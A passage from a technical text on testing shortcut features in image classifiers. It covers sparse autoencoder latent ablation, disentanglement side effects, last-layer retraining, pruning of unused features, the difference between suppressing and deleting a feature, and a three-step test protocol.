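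An addition can also fail to change the intended feature. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, raise or lower a latent and convert the altered activations back into a picture. The pictures that most activated one bird latent left it unclear whether the latent represented pale tail feathers, the bird's pose or flight. Raising the latent turned the tail white, which showed that it represented the feathers. But for latents of single patches, the response went in the intended direction in only 64.4 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. For latents of the CLS token, which the researchers changed through combinations of patch latents, the figure was 87.0 percent. An addition test should therefore confirm that the intended feature changed.

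### The aircraft study

In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) compared editing and ablation on the same latents. The classifier was a ConvNeXt-Tiny that recognised 70 families of aircraft with 92.2 percent accuracy. Its last stage produces 768 activations at each of 49 positions in an image, and Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on these activations. Sharma tested eight latents with recognisable themes, including landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. None responded to only one part. The landing gear latents, for example, also responded to areas near the engines.

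For each latent, Sharma took the 50 test patches that activated it most and blurred either the patch alone or a three-by-three square of patches around it. As a control, Sharma applied the same blur at a random place in the same image. Sharma also ablated each latent by setting it to zero, either at its most active position or at all 49 positions, and ablated a randomly chosen latent as a control. Sharma measured the effect of each ablation against an unablated SAE reconstruction, so that reconstruction error would not count as an effect of the latent.

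| Intervention | Drop in true-class score | Drop in control | Changed predictions (%) | Changed in control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur one patch | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Blur three by three patches | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22.0 | 4.5 |
| Ablate latent at one position | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate latent at all positions | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0 | 0 |

The latents clearly marked regions that mattered, but ablating a latent everywhere had only about 2 percent of the effect of blurring the larger region. The gap was larger for a latent that responded mainly to flap track fairings, the pods under an airliner's wings. Blurring the larger region changed 54 percent of the predictions, while ablating the latent everywhere lowered the score by 0.012.

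Part of the gap arises because a blur changes much more than an ablation does. A blur can alter all 768 activations at many positions, whereas an ablation removes one of 8,192 latents. Ablating a latent at a single position has even less effect, because the classifier then averages over all 49 positions. The control for the ablations was also easy to beat, because a randomly chosen latent may well be inactive in the picture, in which case setting it to zero changes nothing.

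Sharma concludes that the evidence is spread over several latents and positions. That is plausible, especially because the SAE's sparsity penalty was an average over all latents, so each active latent added very little to it. But the classifier could also be using something else in the same region, as in the last row of the wolf table, which would likewise produce a large effect from editing and a small one from ablation. Distinguishing these explanations would require ablating all the latents active in the region together, which Sharma leaves to future work. The study also covers only one classifier and eight hand-picked latents, all for aircraft parts. A shortcut such as a watermark might depend on fewer latents.

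### What a single latent can establish

A classifier may rely on a feature even if ablating one latent has little effect. For example, if four latents encode snow, ablating any one of them might lower the wolf score only slightly, while ablating all four lowers it from 1.4 to 0.6. Ablating a larger group can also make a feature seem important when it isn't, because removing enough latents will change any prediction. A fair comparison needs random groups with the same number of latents and similar activations.

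A large effect needs checking too, because it may depend on one training run of the SAE. For *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained five SAEs with different seeds on the same layer of an image encoder, and did this in three settings with DINOv2 or SigLIP. Li paired latents from different SAEs by direction, ablated the two separately, and compared the changes in the encoder's output, δ and δ′:

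error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖².

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. This limit is fairly generous, since a change in the right direction but half the right size just passes. Depending on the setting, 12 to 70 percent of the pairs passed, compared with none when the second SAE had random directions. Two latents with the same direction can still fail if they are active in different parts of the picture. Li could predict the outcome with few errors by comparing what the two latents add to the layer, which takes much less computation than running the rest of the network for every ablation.

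### Disentangled features with tangled effects

Removing snow is a useful repair only if the wolf's shape stays intact. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *From Isolation to Entanglement* that a high disentanglement score doesn't guarantee this, although they tested two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and no image classifiers.

They generated sentences with known values of four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. SAE latents scored high on DCI disentanglement and low on completeness, so most latents followed one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. The researchers then took the latent that correlated most with each concept value, set it to five times its maximum activation, and measured the change in every concept near the output. The selectivity of a latent is

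selectivity = |change in its own concept value| / Σ |changes in values of the other concepts|.

A selectivity of 1 means that the side effects together equal the intended effect. Mean selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across the models, types of SAE and levels of correlation in the training data. Since the sum covers seven to nine other values, a selectivity of 0.3 means that these values changed by an average of about 40 percent of the intended amount. Some latents were much more selective, with values above 1.

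When the researchers changed two latents at once, the effects were also almost perfectly additive, matching the sum of the separate changes with R² values of at least 0.98. Two latents can therefore act without interfering with each other even when each affects several concepts.

For example, suppose a latent in the wolf classifier is active exactly when the image contains snow, so its disentanglement is 1. The direction it adds to the activations could still be 0.9 times the snow direction plus 0.44 times the shape direction. Ablating it for a wolf on snow then lowers the score by 0.98 instead of 0.8, because this also removes part of the shape signal. These side effects depend on the latent's direction and on the later layers, while the disentanglement score depends on when the latent is active.

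Setting a latent to five times its maximum is a harsh test, and a milder ablation might have smaller side effects. The result means that developers have to measure side effects directly, whatever the disentanglement score, but it doesn't establish how often image classifiers have this problem.

### Why retraining the last layer is not always enough

The repairs described so far subtract an already identified feature, using its relevance, its component of the class score (SpuFix), or a CAV orthogonal to the others. Another approach is to retrain the last layer on a small, balanced set of images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the class. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) examines why this can leave part of the shortcut in place.

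They used composite pictures with a handwritten digit from MNIST in the top half and a photograph from CIFAR-10 in the bottom half. The label names the object in the photograph, but each digit usually appears with one class. Because the halves are separate, one can replace either with the same half of another picture. Let Ecore be the resulting change in the network's output when the photograph changes, and Espu the change when the digit changes. Both add up the absolute changes over all outputs. The measure is

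core effect percentage = average of Ecore / (Ecore + Espu) × 100.

The value is 100 if only the photograph matters and 0 if only the digit does. For a single unit, a value near 50 means it mixes the two. The table gives the values for the final predictions.

| Training | Core effect percentage |
|---|---|
| Digits unrelated to classes | 95.6 |
| Digits tied to classes, ordinary training | 69.9 |
| Last layer retrained | 81.6 |
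| Last layer retrained with an additional layer | 83.0 |
| Last layer and last convolutional layer retrained | 85.7 |
| Last layer and attention module trained | 95.2 |

Retraining the last layer closed slightly less than half of the gap between 69.9 and 95.6. Chew and Wang attribute the rest to global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its average before the last layer. Most feature maps responded to both digits and objects, but at different positions. Suppose a map has four positions, with the values 4 and 0 in the digit half and 4 and 0 in the object half. Its average is 2. For another picture, the values could be 8 and 0 in the digit half and 0 and 0 in the object half. The average would still be 2, so the last layer could not distinguish the two pictures from this unit's average alone.

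Their alternative replaces the average with a weighted sum,

hj = Σp ajp·Ajp,

where Ajp is the value of map j at position p. A small attention module calculates the weights ajp from the picture's own feature maps, so it can favour the object wherever it appears. The researchers train only this module and the last layer, on 1,000 balanced pictures. When they trained the same module to recognise the digits instead, the core effect percentage fell to 6.1, so both kinds of information were still available before pooling.

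Mixed units don't fully explain why last-layer retraining falls short. In the wolf classifier, equal weights on u1 and u2 cancel the snow signal completely, because shape and snow still have separate directions. Retraining fails when pooling makes the directions overlap, or when 1,000 pictures are too few to find the right combination of 512 units. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

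The attention module beat last-layer retraining on all six collections in the main comparison, by 1.2 to 4.0 percentage points on pictures that break the correlation. On the composites, accuracy on these pictures rose from 67.5 percent with ordinary training to 75.6 percent with a retrained last layer and 79.0 percent with attention. Accuracy improved less than the core effect percentage, probably because ignoring the digit doesn't make a network better at recognising objects. The attention module gave no clear advantage when core and spurious features covered the same pixels, as with coloured digits, so it would be of little use against a colour cast or JPEG compression.

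### Pruning what clean pictures do not use

Balanced pictures require somebody to know the shortcut. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, consider a user who has downloaded a classifier and has only clean pictures, on which both the predictions and the heatmaps look right. Their method weakens whatever these pictures hardly use. In its simplest form, it multiplies the activation hi of each unit by

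ci = E[hi²] / (E[hi²] + λ),

where E is the average over the clean pictures and λ sets the strength of the pruning. A unit that is never active gets a factor of 0, and a very active one stays almost unchanged. A second version applies the same rule to principal components, after subtracting the average activations.

The wolf classifier shows why the second version matters. Suppose we lower the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.5, so that the classifier recognises wolves on grass, and use clean pictures of which half show a wolf on grass and half show only grass. Both u1 and u2 respond to wolf shape, so with λ = 0.01 both keep 96 percent of their activation. An empty snowfield still scores 0.77 and is classified as a wolf. The principal components, however, are the shape and snow directions. Snow never varies in these pictures, so its factor is 0. The snowfield's score therefore drops to 0.01, while a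 wolf on grass still scores 0.59.

Linhardt and colleagues tested the method by adding the shortcut to every test picture of every class. A network for handwritten digits had learned to associate a three-pixel mark with the digit 8, and adding the mark reduced its accuracy by about 30 percent. After pruning, the mark made almost no difference. On skin photographs, the principal component version was the only method to raise accuracy on pictures with coloured plasters by more than 10 points, but it did not remove the effect completely. Retraining the whole network on clean pictures barely changed its accuracy on pictures with plasters, because the clean pictures did little to penalize reliance on plasters.

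The method did not improve accuracy for mountain bikes with a grey border, where the border already had little effect. It can also prune core features that the clean pictures lack. Linhardt and colleagues chose the strongest pruning that kept validation accuracy within 5 percent of the original, but this overall limit can hide losses in small groups. In a classifier for blond hair, pruning reduced the influence of shirt collars, and the classifier then identified more of the blond men and more of the blond people with neckties. It identified fewer of the blond people with hats or in blurry pictures, where the hair is hard to see and the classifier had depended on weaker clues.

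### Suppressed or deleted

A repaired classifier may stop responding to a feature that is still in its representation. This is harmless while the classifier is unchanged, but the feature could become active again if another developer adapts the network to a new task. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied the difference between hiding a feature and deleting it, using a small artificial network that compresses 16 known features into four numbers and reconstructs them. The network is not an image classifier, but it allowed them to trace each feature exactly.

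Researchers trained the network to stop outputting feature B, which lay on the same axis as feature A but in the opposite direction. They kept the first layer fixed. B's output fell almost to zero, and its AUROC for detecting B dropped to 0.505, about chance. They then restored only the constant added to B's output before negative values are set to zero, and the AUROC rose to 0.815. Training had mostly pushed B's signal below zero, where it was cut off.

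A second attempt shows why a recovery test needs inputs without the feature. The researchers removed the output's minus sign to make it positive. This produced much larger values, but the AUROC was only 0.159, and the output was now larger for inputs with A alone than for inputs with B alone. Anyone who looked only at inputs with B would have mistaken the larger values for a recovery.

When the first layer could also change, restoring the constant no longer helped, and a linear readout performed close to chance. But a more flexible readout still detected B with an AUROC of 0.722, compared with 0.931 before suppression. A small amount of noise removed this remaining signal. A linear readout's failure is therefore weak evidence that information about B was deleted, and how much survives depends on which layers the repair can change.

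*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) applies a restoration test to 12 methods for making image classifiers forget a class. It copies the class's SAE latents from the original network into the altered one and checks whether the old predictions return. If they do, the later layers still respond to the feature, but the earlier layers may no longer produce it, since the copied values came from the original network.

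### A test protocol

Before testing a diagnosis or a repair, the researcher should write down the suspected feature, the intervention and the expected change. Three checks then cover the main ways the result can be misleading.

1. **Test on held-out pictures that break the shortcut.** For the wolf classifier, these are wolves without snow and snow without wolves. They must not have played a part in finding the feature, fitting its direction or choosing the strength of the repair. An accuracy of 80 percent on 100 pictures has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so small improvements require several hundred pictures of each kind.

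2. **Compare with random directions.** Change the activations by the same amount along many random directions and record how often the effect is as large. In a layer with 512 units, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 1/√512 ≈ 0.04 with the direction that matters for a class, so almost any real feature will beat it. A harder control is to ablate other latents that are equally active in the same pictures.

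3. **Check the core features for damage.** Compare accuracy before and after the repair for each class and for small groups, such as blurry pictures or partly hidden animals. Then change a core feature and check that the score still responds as before. Removing the unit u1 from the wolf classifier would pass a test on the empty snowfield, whose score falls from 0.8 to 0.1. But the score of a wolf on grass would fall from 0.6 to −0.1.
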